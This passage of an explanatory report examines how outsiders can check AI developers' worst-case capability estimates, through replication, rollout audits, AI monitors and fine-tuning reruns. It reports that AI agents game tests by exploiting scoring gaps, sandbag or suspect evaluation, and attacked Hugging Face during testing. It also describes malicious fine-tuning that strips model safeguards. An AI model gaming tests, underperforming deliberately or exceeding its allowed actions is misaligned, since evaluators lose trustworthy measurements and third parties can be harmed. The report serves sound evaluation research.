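Even a perfect reanalysis can't show that a finding was true of the original sample only by luck. Suppose a psychologist tests 20 false ideas at the usual 5% significance level. On average, one will look significant. If the psychologist publishes only that one, anyone who reanalyzes the data correctly will find the same pattern, because it is in the data, but a new sample of people usually won't show it.

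*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015) reports the best-known test of this kind. The Open Science Collaboration, a group of about 270 researchers, repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals, using the original materials where they could and consulting the original authors. Of the 97 studies that had originally found a significant effect, 35 (36%) found one again. If all 97 effects had been real and as large as reported, the researchers would have expected about 89 successes. The average effect in the repeated studies was half its original size.

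Camerer and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*, repeated 18 experiments from two leading journals. Eleven (61%) replicated, and effects averaged about two thirds of their original size. This may mean that results in experimental economics were more reliable than those in psychology, but 18 studies are too few to be very confident. The project also shows that economists can collect new data when their question can be studied in a laboratory.

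In April 2026, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reported on a much larger project, which attempted to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers in 54 social and behavioral science journals. For 55% of the claims, the replication gave a significant result in the original direction. Across thirteen methods of judging success, the rate ranged from 29% to 75%.

People who repeat a worst-case experiment would also need to agree beforehand on what counts as a successful replication. Suppose the developer's best score was 10 points below a threshold and an outside rerun scored 3 points below it. The rerun did not reproduce the score, but it did reproduce the finding that the model is below the threshold. Both descriptions are accurate, and a developer and a critic would probably choose different ones.

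Journals prefer striking results, so published effects tend to be too large, and replications tend to find smaller ones. A developer's bias would probably run the other way. If the developer unconsciously stops looking for problems once the score is comfortably low, its published scores will tend to be too low, and careful replications should produce higher scores on average, though too few have been run to test this.

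### The dispute over failed replications

When a reanalysis finds a formula error, the original authors usually concede it, as Reinhart and Rogoff did. A failed replication with new data is easier to dispute, because the new study differs from the old one in many ways.

Gilbert, King and colleagues (2016) objected in a *Comment* on the psychology project that some replications would have failed by chance even if every original finding were true, and that a single attempt at each study was too weak a test. In another project, about 35 laboratories had each repeated the same set of studies. In that project's pooled data, 85% of the findings replicated, but Gilbert and colleagues calculated that the one-attempt method would have given only 34%.

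Their third objection was that many replications were poor copies. One original study asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, but its replication asked Americans to imagine those of a honeymoon. The replicators had asked the original researchers to endorse each replication plan in advance. Studies with an endorsed plan replicated 60% of the time, and the others 15%. Gilbert and colleagues concluded that the data were consistent with psychology being highly reproducible.

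Anderson and colleagues (2016) replied for the Open Science Collaboration that the data did not yet justify optimism or pessimism. They pointed out that endorsement was not assigned at random. An author who privately doubts a finding may be less willing to endorse a plan to replicate it, so replications without an endorsement might have failed anyway.

Ebersole and colleagues (2020) tested this part of the argument in *Many Labs 5*. For ten of the studies whose replication plans the original authors had not endorsed, they had experts revise the plans through peer review, then ran both versions in several laboratories. The revisions made almost no difference. The median correlation was 0.05 with the revised plans and 0.04 with the old ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies. Poor copying therefore does not seem to explain most of those failures, though the result from ten studies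 may not hold for all 100.

Two lessons carry over to AI. First, developers can make Gilbert's objection to any outside replication with an inconvenient result, since outsiders will never match the original data, settings and software perfectly. The objection is strongest when outsiders get a lower score, because poor training is an obvious explanation. It is much weaker if their score is higher, since sloppy copying seldom makes a model more capable unless the test answers have leaked. Second, asking the developer to comment on the plan before the run takes little effort and removes some excuses, even if the developer declines to endorse it.

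### A fraud that reviewers missed

In December 2014, *Science* published a study by Michael LaCour and Donald Green reporting that one doorstep conversation of about 20 minutes with a gay canvasser made voters more supportive of same-sex marriage, and that the change lasted for months. The journal's reviewers approved the paper, and Green, a leading expert on field experiments, co-authored it without having seen the raw data.

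David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, then graduate students, admired the study and wanted to extend it. In their pilot, far fewer people agreed to take the survey than LaCour had reported. They asked the survey company how LaCour had achieved such a high response rate, and the company said it had no record of the project.

The low response was suspicious, but LaCour might just have run a better survey. The proof came mainly from the data LaCour had made public. In *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)*, Broockman, Kalla and Aronow (2015) showed that the voters' supposed opinions at the start matched the answers in a 2012 national survey almost perfectly. The later answers looked like the first set with random noise added. Green asked for a retraction as soon as he saw the evidence, and *Science* retracted the paper within days, over LaCour's objection.

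Neither check would have been enough alone. Until Broockman and Kalla tried to repeat the survey, nobody had a strong reason to examine the data so closely. If they hadn't had the data, they would have had only a disappointing pilot, which researchers often blame on themselves. They also needed evidence that LaCour didn't control, and the 2012 survey and the company's records showed that the data could not be what he said they were.

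Broockman and Kalla then ran a real experiment and reported in *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016) that conversations of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people in Miami for at least three months. So something close to the fraudulent study's conclusion turned out to be true. A reanalysis can discredit the evidence for a claim, but finding out whether the claim is right requires new evidence. If outsiders found a serious bug in OpenAI's training run, they would know that the published score was unreliable, but not whether gpt-oss-120b can reach High.

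### Direct and conceptual replication

Psychologists also disagree about how closely a new study should follow the old one. A direct replication copies the original procedure as faithfully as possible, and a conceptual replication tests the same idea in a different way. The nearest equivalents in AI are same-method replication and independent elicitation.

Defenders of conceptual replication argue that a procedure is only a means of producing some psychological state. Stroebe and Strack (2014) point out in *The Alleged Crisis and the Illusion of Exact Replication* that the same words or pictures may affect people differently in another country or decade. An exact copy of an experiment can therefore fail even though the theory is right. It can also succeed merely because it repeats a flaw in the original design. If several different experiments all support an idea, the same flaw is unlikely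 to explain all of their results.

Defenders of direct replication reply that conceptual replications cannot correct a false finding, because researchers treat successes and failures differently. *Is the Replicability Crisis Overblown?* (Pashler and Harris, 2012) explains that researchers publish a successful conceptual replication as support for the original idea, but when one fails, they assume they changed the original experiment too much and leave it unpublished. Over time, the journals fill with apparent support for an effect that may not exist.

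Research on unconscious "priming" is the usual example. In a famous 1996 experiment, students walked more slowly down a corridor after working with words associated with old age. Many variations on the idea followed, but they did not expose a problem that Doyen and colleagues (2012) found by repeating the original experiment closely. When they timed people with infrared beams instead of a stopwatch, the effect disappeared. It came back when they led the experimenters to expect slow walking.

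The two sides are partly answering different questions. A direct replication tests whether the reported result was real, and a conceptual replication tests whether the idea behind it holds more widely. *What is replication?* (Nosek and Errington, 2020) avoids these labels by counting a study as a replication if people agree in advance that either outcome would change their confidence in the original claim. This rules out the habit of accepting successes and explaining away failures.

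The case for conceptual replication is stronger for worst-case estimates than in psychology. Psychologists usually claim that an effect exists, so a different experiment that finds nothing is hard to interpret. A worst-case claim covers every affordable method, so if outsiders push the model past the threshold using their own method, the developer cannot object that the procedure was different.

Pashler and Harris's worry still applies, but to different results. Outsiders who push a model past a threshold have a result that will attract wide interest, while those who fail have little to publish and may reasonably suspect that they weren't skilled enough. Yet those failures are the only outside evidence that could support the developer's estimate. The apparent lack of published attempts to repeat OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning could mean that several capable teams tried and failed, or that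 nobody tried. Readers could tell which if outsiders registered their attempts before starting.

### Which discipline AI experiments resemble

Economists who study national economies have to rely on reanalysis because they cannot rerun the postwar period with different levels of debt. They can wait for more years of data or study other countries, but Clemens would class much of that as extension rather than replication. Psychologists can usually recruit a few hundred more people, so they are more inclined to treat an effect as doubtful until someone else has found it.

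Outsiders assessing a costly elicitation experiment are in roughly the same position as the economists, because the experiment happens once, few people can afford to repeat it, and the decision that depends on it cannot be delayed. Herndon's case suggests that the most useful thing a developer can provide is its working files, including the code that turned raw results into published scores. OpenAI's reviewers had less to work with than Herndon did, since their rollouts came from another model.

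Data from an internal AI experiment are harder to check than economic statistics. Those statistics mostly come from governments, so a suspicious reader can compare a paper's figures with the source. In an internal AI experiment, the developer produces nearly all the records itself. This is closer to the case of LaCour's survey, where the decisive evidence had to come from another source. There is no sign that OpenAI fabricated anything, but honest mistakes in how a developer records its results raise the same difficulty, because outsiders have no independent records for comparison.

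In other respects, AI experiments are easier to repeat than psychology experiments because a model can be copied exactly. Anyone who downloads gpt-oss-120b has the same starting point that OpenAI had, whereas a psychologist always gets different participants. Gilbert's complaint about Americans standing in for Israelis therefore doesn't apply to the starting model, though a similar complaint applies when outsiders use different training data or a different harness. A team in 2026 can also apply the newest methods to exactly the model that OpenAI released in August 2025, which nobody can do with the students of 1996 or the economy of 1951.

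Repeating the experiment takes money, expertise and access to the training recipe, all of which somebody could in principle supply. An economist who relies on reanalysis does so because no budget would make replication possible, whereas a developer, or a government that depends on the developer's estimate, is choosing not to pay for replication. That may be the right choice when the model is far below the threshold, but unlike the economist, they need to justify it in terms of cost and risk.

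Because a trained model can be copied exactly, some reruns reveal less than a replication in psychology does. When psychologists repeat a study on new people, they find out whether the first result was luck. Rerunning the same tests on the same trained model reduces chance variation in its answers, but it can't show whether the result depended on luck in training. That would take a second training run with the same recipe, which is the expensive part of replication.

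How much a reanalysis would add depends mainly on where the errors are. In the earlier worked example, the developer's estimate starts with an 80% chance of being right, and 30% of wrong estimates come from hidden execution faults. Suppose a reanalyst catches 30% of visible design flaws, like a single journal reviewer, and thinks of an untried strategy 10% of the time. Suppose the reanalyst also catches 90% of the execution faults that happened after the model produced its rollouts, such as scoring or arithmetic errors, but only 10% of the faults in training. These rates are guesses. As before, a correct estimate passes 90% of the time.

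| Where the execution faults are | Probability that the estimate is right after it passes a reanalysis |
|---|---|
| All in training | 81% |
| Half in training, half in scoring and analysis | 84% |
| All in scoring and analysis | 86% |

If all the faults are in training, the records add nothing to what the same person would learn from reading the paper, and the figure is 81% either way. The economics cases all concern faults in analysis. Herndon and Aiken's team found mistakes in how researchers had handled data that were more or less sound. If a worst-case experiment goes wrong in training, a reanalyst will be carefully analysing scores from the wrong model.

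## What rollouts and logs can and cannot verify

An AI experiment's working files are mostly rollouts, along with data such as token counts and error codes. A developer can share these files without sharing the model, and outsiders can read them without owning the computers that produced them. Auditing rollouts is therefore probably the most practical way to reanalyze a worst-case experiment.

Researchers have begun to standardize log analysis. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) set out a general procedure in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, which staff of the British and American government AI institutes and of METR helped to write. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a pass rate means little until someone has looked at how the model passed or failed. Both papers are written mainly for evaluators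 who have their own logs. An outside auditor must also rely on the developer, who produced the logs and decides which ones to share.

### Which model, harness and budget

The auditor starts by establishing how the rollouts were produced. OpenAI recommends that evaluation reports state the model, its reasoning setting, its tools, the harness, any active safeguards, and the budget in tokens, attempts, time and money. An auditor can check much of this against the files. Token counts show how many tokens the model used, and error codes show how many attempts ended because the budget ran out. If a third of the attempts stopped at the limit, the score depends on the budget as much as on the model's ability.

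The model's identity is harder to confirm. The developer's software writes the model's name in the log, and one name can cover several versions saved at different points in training. Auditors with access to the weights could rerun some of the prompts and compare the results, but OpenAI has not released its fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss. Everyone knew that the reviewers' rollouts came from o4-mini, but a mix-up between two versions of gpt-oss-120b would have been much harder to notice.

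Reconstructing the harness can also take some work, because the model's instructions may come partly from the test, partly from the harness and partly from the company that serves the model. The work is worthwhile, as *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) shows. This project compares AI agents, which are models that use tools to work through tasks on their own. For τ-Bench, a test of customer service agents, it used an official harness that gave the agent worked examples taken from the test itself. The researchers discovered this from the logs only after they had finished evaluating the agent.

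### How many rollouts to read

An auditor has to sample the transcripts because there are too many to read in full. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested agents based on nine models on 71 hacking challenges, it produced 6,390 transcripts, many as long as a novel.

Suppose a fraction $f$ of all the rollouts contain some fault, and the auditor draws $n$ of them at random. The chance that the sample contains no fault is

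$$(1-f)^n$$

The 95% upper bound is the value of $f$ at which this chance falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly $3/n$. So if an auditor reads 300 random rollouts and finds no fault, the fault rate is probably below about 1%.

| Rollouts read, no fault found | Upper bound on the fault rate | The same, if the reader notices only half of faults | Chance that a 1% fault escapes the sample |
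|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 19% | 74% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.9% | 37% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% | Under 0.1% |

A bound of 1% on faulty rollouts is often good enough. If a score is a simple average of passes and failures, faults in 1% of the rollouts can't move it by more than one percentage point, which hardly matters when the model is 10 points below the threshold. The same fault rate may matter a lot for other kinds of score. If a challenge counts as solved when any one of 16 attempts succeeds, faults in 1% of the rollouts could in principle change the result on 16% of the challenges. If a claim depends on a handful of attempts, such as OpenAI's finding that no model completed a cyber range unaided, the auditor should read all of them.

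The formula also assumes that faults occur independently across rollouts. A broken task spoils every attempt at it, so 300 rollouts from 50 tasks give at most 50 independent chances to find a broken task. For faults of this kind, $n$ is the number of tasks, and an auditor with limited time should read one attempt at each task before reading a second attempt at any.

### A complete set and a random draw

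None of this arithmetic holds if the developer picks the sample. A developer with 10,000 rollouts could share 300 clean ones even if all the others were faulty. Even an honest developer can mislead an auditor this way, since someone asked for "good examples" will naturally leave out attempts that crashed. It would be better if the developer listed every rollout first and the auditor then chose from the list at random.

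The list must also be complete. Suppose it omits 10% of the rollouts, and the auditor finds nothing wrong in 300 drawn from the rest. The fault rate among the listed rollouts is probably below 1%, but every missing one could be faulty, so the bound for the whole experiment is about 11%. Reading more of the listed rollouts will not lower it much. Such gaps can be innocent, because analysts routinely tidy their data. In their worked example, Dubois and colleagues first filter out empty and incomplete runs. That is reasonable when the analysts know what they have removed, but an auditor who receives only the filtered set can't tell how often the harness crashed.

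Dubois and colleagues also recommend deliberately choosing some transcripts to read, such as attempts that hit a token limit, successes that took suspiciously few steps, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. Targeted reading is better than random reading for finding faults, but finding none this way does not put a bound on the fault rate. A good audit would do both kinds of reading and report the results separately.

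### What to look for

| Fault | Effect on the score | Typical sign in a rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Too low | The model declines, or drifts into some harmless related activity |
| Broken task or tool | Too low | Repeated error messages, or a task that stronger models fail more often than weaker ones |
| Giving up | Too low | The model declares the task unsolvable or asks the user for help |
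| Deliberate underperformance | Too low | The model reasons about what a high score would lead to |
| Leaked answer | Too high | The model finds a published solution |
| Cheating | Too high | The model exploits a gap in the scoring |

When a developer claims that a model is below a threshold, the dangerous faults are those that lower its score, and they are fairly common. In AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, one agent refused in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy filter in 30%. Several agents often gave up on difficult tasks. None of these failures shows that a model lacked the skill.

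Malicious fine-tuning is supposed to remove refusals, so counting those that remain directly checks whether it worked. Searching for set phrases is not enough, because models decline in many ways. When Dubois and colleagues searched the logs of hacking tests for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", they missed refusals that a person could see. They then had an AI model sort each transcript into one of four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal.

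Kirgis and colleagues found faults in half of τ-Bench's 50 airline tasks, in which an agent deals with a simulated customer. They first looked for tasks that almost no agent passed and that stronger agents failed relatively often. AI models then judged from the logs whether each answer deserved to pass, without seeing its official score, and the researchers checked every task by hand. Nine tasks contradicted the policy the agent had to follow, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

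Across 13 models, the average share of tasks that an agent passed five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0% once the researchers excluded the faulty half. These figures imply that the agents did so on only about 1.6% of the faulty tasks. The doubling reflects the test more than the agents, since excluding tasks that nobody can pass will always raise a score. But anyone who compared the original score with a threshold of, say, 30% would have reached the wrong conclusion. The researchers later learned that another team had already reported many of the same faults, which suggests that competent readers of the same logs can agree.

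Leaked answers and cheating seem to be rarer, at least on some tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its own logs for successes that depended on either. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, it found such successes in 0.3% of the logs, which it treats as a lower bound. At that rate, a random sample of 100 rollouts would contain no such case 74% of the time, and an auditor would need to read about 1,000 to have a 95% chance of drawing one. The rate also varies between models. CAISI counted three cases for GPT-5, one for o3 and none for the nine other models it listed, so a clean audit of one model is weak evidence about another.

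### Using AI to read the transcripts

At this scale, AI models will do most of the reading. CAISI has several models review each transcript and rate their confidence in any suspected cheating from 1 to 10, and it counts a case if the average is at least 5. These reviews became more reliable when CAISI gave the models the intended solution to each task, so a developer that wants a useful audit should share its intended solutions as well as its rollouts.

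According to Dubois and colleagues, AI readers sometimes start doing the task in the transcript instead of grading it, or report content that isn't there. Asking them to cite the relevant lines helps. Dubois and colleagues also advise comparing the AI's labels with human ones, including on transcripts the AI did not flag. An auditor who checks only flagged transcripts can find false alarms but not misses.

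OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports how an AI monitor performed on a related task, spotting misbehavior by the company's own coding agents. The monitor rated the behavior as serious 97.6% of the time on 21 real transcripts that staff had labeled as serious, and 69% of the time on 63 borderline transcripts. The researchers then removed the description of each type of misbehavior from the monitor's instructions to see how it would handle a type nobody had anticipated. Without those descriptions, it rated fewer than half of the serious cases as serious, although it gave 95% of them at least the next rating down.

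Human reviewers at OpenAI mainly look at the transcripts with higher ratings. If an auditor did the same and the same rates applied, 300 clean rollouts would put an upper bound of about 1% on how often a familiar fault occurs, but a bound of more than 2% for an unfamiliar one.

### Rescoring after cheating

After labeling the faults, the auditor rescores the affected attempts, recalculates the result and compares it with the published figure. METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 shows how large the difference can be.

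In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR describes how it measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human working time) that the model completes half the time. The model attempts each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. AI models, keyword searches and people flag runs that look like cheating, and several human reviewers examine the flagged runs and settle the scores. METR then fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length, and reads off the length at which the chance is 50%. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

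This review cut GPT-5.4's horizon from about 13 hours to about 6. The calculation can also go wrong. In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its published measurements. METR releases its raw data and analysis code, so outsiders can at least recheck the calculation.

Six hours may not be the right worst-case estimate, though. METR's standard practice is to count a cheating run as a failure, but a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the task without cheating. Counting the run as a failure is cautious when trying to show that a model can do something, but it is the less cautious choice when trying to show that a model is safely below a threshold.

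METR (2026) faced a severe form of this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer.

| Treatment of the cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
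| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Discarding the runs left no data for several of the longest tasks, so the interval became extremely wide. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. Careful reading showed that the original measurement was unreliable, but getting a better one would require closing the shortcuts and running the tasks again.

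Some people would count the cheating as a success, because real attackers don't care about the rules of a test. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a test is supposed to predict what an agent will do elsewhere, and a shortcut in one test may not exist anywhere else. Their argument is convincing for most skills but less so for hacking. In CAISI's logs, some agents crashed a target server instead of exploiting the flaw they were supposed to use. They had not shown the skill being tested, but real attackers also crash servers. An auditor of a cybersecurity estimate should probably report such cases separately rather than score them as plain failures.

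### Deliberate underperformance

Some failures may be sandbagging, where a model does badly on purpose. Apollo Research tests models for deception, and its list of assessments, *Scheming research*, records evidence of sandbagging in a pre-release version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. An auditor who has the model's reasoning may be able to see sandbagging directly. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which o3 reasoned that doing too well on physics questions would lead to a penalty, so it should answer some wrongly.

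Apollo's test of GPT-5.5 gave a less clear result. Apollo gave the model a reason to score below 50% by letting it learn that a high score might lead the developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-5.5 answered 99.6% of the questions correctly, so the scores alone showed no sign of sandbagging. But in 52% of the samples, the reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intend). The figure was 0% when Apollo gave it no reason to score low. In some samples, the model named the kind of test it was taking.

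The good score may therefore show only that GPT-5.5 doesn't sandbag when it suspects that someone is checking. This worry is partly eased by how well the model did when it voiced no suspicion. Even if every wrong answer had come from the 48% of samples without clear signs of suspicion, the model would still have been right in about 99.2% of them. Overall, Apollo found no evidence that GPT-5.5 posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than earlier models.

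The partial answer fails if the model can suspect a test without writing that it does. In a study of experimental training runs, OpenAI describes reasoning about tests and grading so elaborate that its researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was being evaluated. Apollo's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, as quoted by the news site Forkast, warns of the same difficulty. A model that mentions tests less often may be less aware of them, or its awareness may be "less visible to evaluators". So although an explicit plan to underperform is strong evidence of sandbagging, the absence of one is much weaker evidence of good faith.

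### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes in unusual detail how outsiders work from a developer's rollouts, though it concerns an incident rather than a capability estimate.

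OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts in total, including the agents' unedited reasoning. The investigators could request more data but could not retrieve any themselves. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Transcripts chosen that way are useful for studying the attack but can't show how common any behavior was. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which they already had.

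To test whether the new set was complete, they then drew 100 random messages that the agents had sent one another and searched the transcripts for the action behind each. They concluded that agents in their set had sent well over 95% of the messages. Many transcripts had gaps, however, so the set captured only a little over 90% of the activity. With a sample of 100, that figure could easily be off by six points in either direction.

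This test was possible because OpenAI had stored the messages separately from the transcripts. An auditor of a worst-case experiment would need a similar second record, perhaps the list of jobs the developer's computers ran or the computing bill.

A complete set of transcripts may still be inaccurate. METR estimates that over 7% of the transcripts contained tool outputs that did not reflect what had actually run.

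Many transcripts also ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. This used roughly $400,000 in computing credits provided by OpenAI. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only part of it. One agent missed a large amount of data for a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, which made its behavior sound more innocent than it was.

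GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident. The investigators saw no sign that it lied in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. They think a human with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, though people could not have read so much in six days. An auditor can reduce these problems by using a model from a different developer, or by reading a small random sample by hand and treating the AI's findings as leads.

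### What no set of rollouts shows

Even complete and accurate rollouts give only indirect evidence about strategies the developer never tried. If many attempts failed because the model lacked a tool, an attacker would presumably add it, and Kirgis and colleagues report that adding missing tools often improves performance by more than 10%. But the records can't show how well this particular model would have performed with a different harness or new training data.

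Rollouts and logs also can't reveal training runs that the developer left out. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model five times with the same recipe, and the scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of the five will on average score about 3.5 points above a typical run. An attacker who did the same could keep the best version. If the developer shares rollouts from only one of the other runs, an auditor could confirm every score in the files and still endorse an estimate that is too low.

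Test rollouts also don't show whether the developer tuned the training well. Like a training bug, a poor learning rate (the setting that controls how much each training step changes the model) produces no distinctive pattern in them. Training logs would help more, for instance by showing that scores were still rising when training stopped, but verifying a training run from its records has its own difficulties.

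Finally, rollouts show only how a model behaved under the conditions of the test. When AISI's hacking tests of GPT-5.5 reached their token limits, performance was still rising, so the rollouts cannot show where it would have leveled off. METR believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Models may also suspect an evaluation more often in a test than in ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, OpenAI researchers found that simulations of real use came close to the rate at which models suspect an evaluation in real use, while traditional tests did not match it.

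Outsiders need to run a model to find out how it behaves under conditions the logs don't cover. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not query the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it and barred even its own researchers from using it. The investigators could read what roughly a thousand copies of the model had done that week, but they could not change an instruction and see what it did instead.

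## Repeating the experiment in whole or in part

When a model is small, or a test involves no training, outsiders can afford to run their own experiments. Two groups did so with Evo 2, a biological model, within a year of its release. Their work is probably the best public example of outsiders checking a developer's safeguard by retraining the model.

### Restoring what Evo 2's developers left out

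Evo 2 is an AI model trained on DNA much as a chatbot is trained on text, and it can predict the effects of mutations or write new sequences. Its developers, mainly scientists at the Arc Institute, the chipmaker Nvidia and several universities, kept viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans) out of the training data. They wanted to avoid spreading "the capability to manipulate and design pathogenic human viruses", as quoted in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025). *Evo 2*, an Arc Institute post marking the model's publication in *Nature* in 2026, reports that the exclusion weakened the model's predictions about human viruses.

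That result describes the model as released, not what it can do after someone trains it on the missing data.

Black and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans, and kept 12 others for testing. As a control, they fine-tuned a second copy on viruses that infect only bacteria. They measured perplexity, which reflects a model's uncertainty about the next letter of a sequence, so lower scores are better. DNA has four letters, and a model that gave each equal probability would score 4. They also tested whether each version could identify mutations that help the COVID-19 virus escape antibodies. None of the versions had been trained on that virus. On this test, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

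| Version of Evo 2 | Perplexity on the 110 training viruses | Perplexity on the 12 held-back viruses | Escape test |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 3.84 | 3.83 | About chance |
| Fine-tuned on bacterial viruses | 3.73 | 3.73 | About chance |
| Fine-tuned on human viruses | 2.16 | 3.55 | 0.59 |

The escape test is the better evidence that some ability returned, because the large drop on the training viruses may be mostly memorization, and the difference from the control on the held-back viruses was not statistically significant. An existing specialized tool scores 0.8 on the escape test, so an attacker would gain little from using the fine-tuned model for this task. The researchers had limited computing and had to shorten the stretch of DNA the model considers at once from a million letters to about 4,000, which may have lowered their scores.

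Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested the same version of Evo 2 with BioRiskEval, a larger set of tests. After they fine-tuned the model on close relatives of a virus species it had not been trained on, it predicted that species' genetic sequences about as well as harmless DNA from its original training. This took 50 training steps, or 0.72 hours on one H100, a common data-center chip. Fine-tuning on more distant relatives helped much less. In one virus family, 1,000 steps lowered perplexity on an unseen genus by about 20%, and in another, 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

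They also tested how well the model predicts the effects of mutations in human viruses. The released model's predictions had a correlation of only 0.034 with laboratory measurements (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). This low score had served as evidence that the model had learned little about the subject. Fine-tuning for 28.9 GPU-hours raised it to 0.164. But Wei and colleagues got 0.159 from the unmodified model, on most of the same data, by fitting a simple formula to its internal activity instead of using its normal output. So the original score was low partly because the usual test missed what the model had already learned. A careful reader might have suspected this, but showing it required running the model.

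The two studies are good evidence that leaving out training data does not reliably keep a capability out of an open model. But these scores suggest that the restored capability probably does not make Evo 2 dangerous. Scale AI, where several of the researchers worked, describes the correlation on the mutation test as far too low for reliable malicious use.

### More tokens for an unchanged model

Outsiders can also raise a score by letting a model work for longer. In AISI's cyber ranges, using ten times as many tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and AISI expects further gains beyond the 100 million tokens it tried.

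AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports similar results on other tests. Models solved about 8% of its narrower hacking tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens. No model with a budget below 30 million tokens completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of hacking task that the strongest models complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours to about 14 hours.

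Extra tokens do not help on every test. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model's score leveled off within its usual token budget. AISI thinks budgets matter most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. A low token limit is therefore probably a bigger worry for OpenAI's cybersecurity results than for its biology questions.

AISI also found a pattern that outsiders could use to judge whether a developer's budget was large enough. The minimum number of tokens $N$ that an agent needs for a task grows with the time $t$ that a skilled person would take:

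$$N\propto t^{\beta},\qquad \beta\approx 0.7\text{ to }1.0$$

A 20-hour task therefore needs roughly 8 to 20 times as many tokens as a one-hour task. Individual tasks vary a lot around the trend, which AISI has checked only for hacking and software engineering. Still, a developer that gives both tasks the same small token budget will probably learn little from failures on the longer one.

### Fine-tuning larger models

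A limit on training can mislead in the same way as a limit on tokens. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) studied six defenses meant to help open-weight models resist malicious fine-tuning. Researchers typically test such defenses against a fixed amount of training, but an attacker who has the weights can keep training. Across four models and 72 longer runs, every defended model ended up more harmful than it was at release. However, one defense kept harmfulness low on one model, and some attacks damaged the model's general ability.

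*Feyospace-v1* (Li, W and colleagues, 2026) describes how an independent team of seven people fine-tuned open-weight models for hacking. The team's three models improved by an average of about 24% on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, and by about 10% on capture-the-flag challenges. On September 1, 2026, one of them ranked tenth on the CyberGym leaderboard, with a 63% success rate.

This team used supervised fine-tuning, which Wallace and colleagues had tried briefly on gpt-oss for cybersecurity and found to help little. The comparison weakens OpenAI's argument that few groups outside the major labs could reveal much about the worst case, though it does not show that OpenAI under-elicited gpt-oss, because the models and tests differ.

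### What the computing costs

No outside evaluator seems to have published the cost of fine-tuning a frontier-scale open-weight model to its worst case, but rental prices allow a rough estimate. *CT0* (2026), a paper about a cybersecurity model, cites on-demand rates of about \$1 to \$2.40 per GPU-hour in October 2026. If an H100 rents at those rates, the 28.9-hour Evo 2 run would now cost less than \$70, and the 50-step run less than \$2. These figures leave out staff time and failed attempts, which usually cost more than the final run.

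In OpenAI's threat model, Wallace and colleagues assumed that the attacker had a seven-figure computing budget but lacked the computing and expertise to train a gpt-oss-level model from scratch. OpenAI's model card puts the original training run of gpt-oss-120b at 2.1 million H100-hours, which would cost roughly \$2 million to \$5 million at the same 2026 prices. Because that is also a seven-figure sum, the assumption about computing no longer looks safe, though the attacker may still lack the expertise.

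For the options below, suppose that a developer's malicious fine-tuning cost \$2 million, or a million GPU-hours at \$2 each.

| Option | Stages it covers | Assumed computing cost | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders test the developer's fine-tuned model | Tests and scoring | \$20,000 | Whether the training worked well |
| Reviewers specify experiments that the developer runs | Any stage the developer agrees to | Depends on the experiment; the developer pays | Whether the developer ran them correctly |
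| Outsiders repeat the work on a model a tenth the size | Training, tests and scoring | \$200,000 | Whether the result holds at full size |
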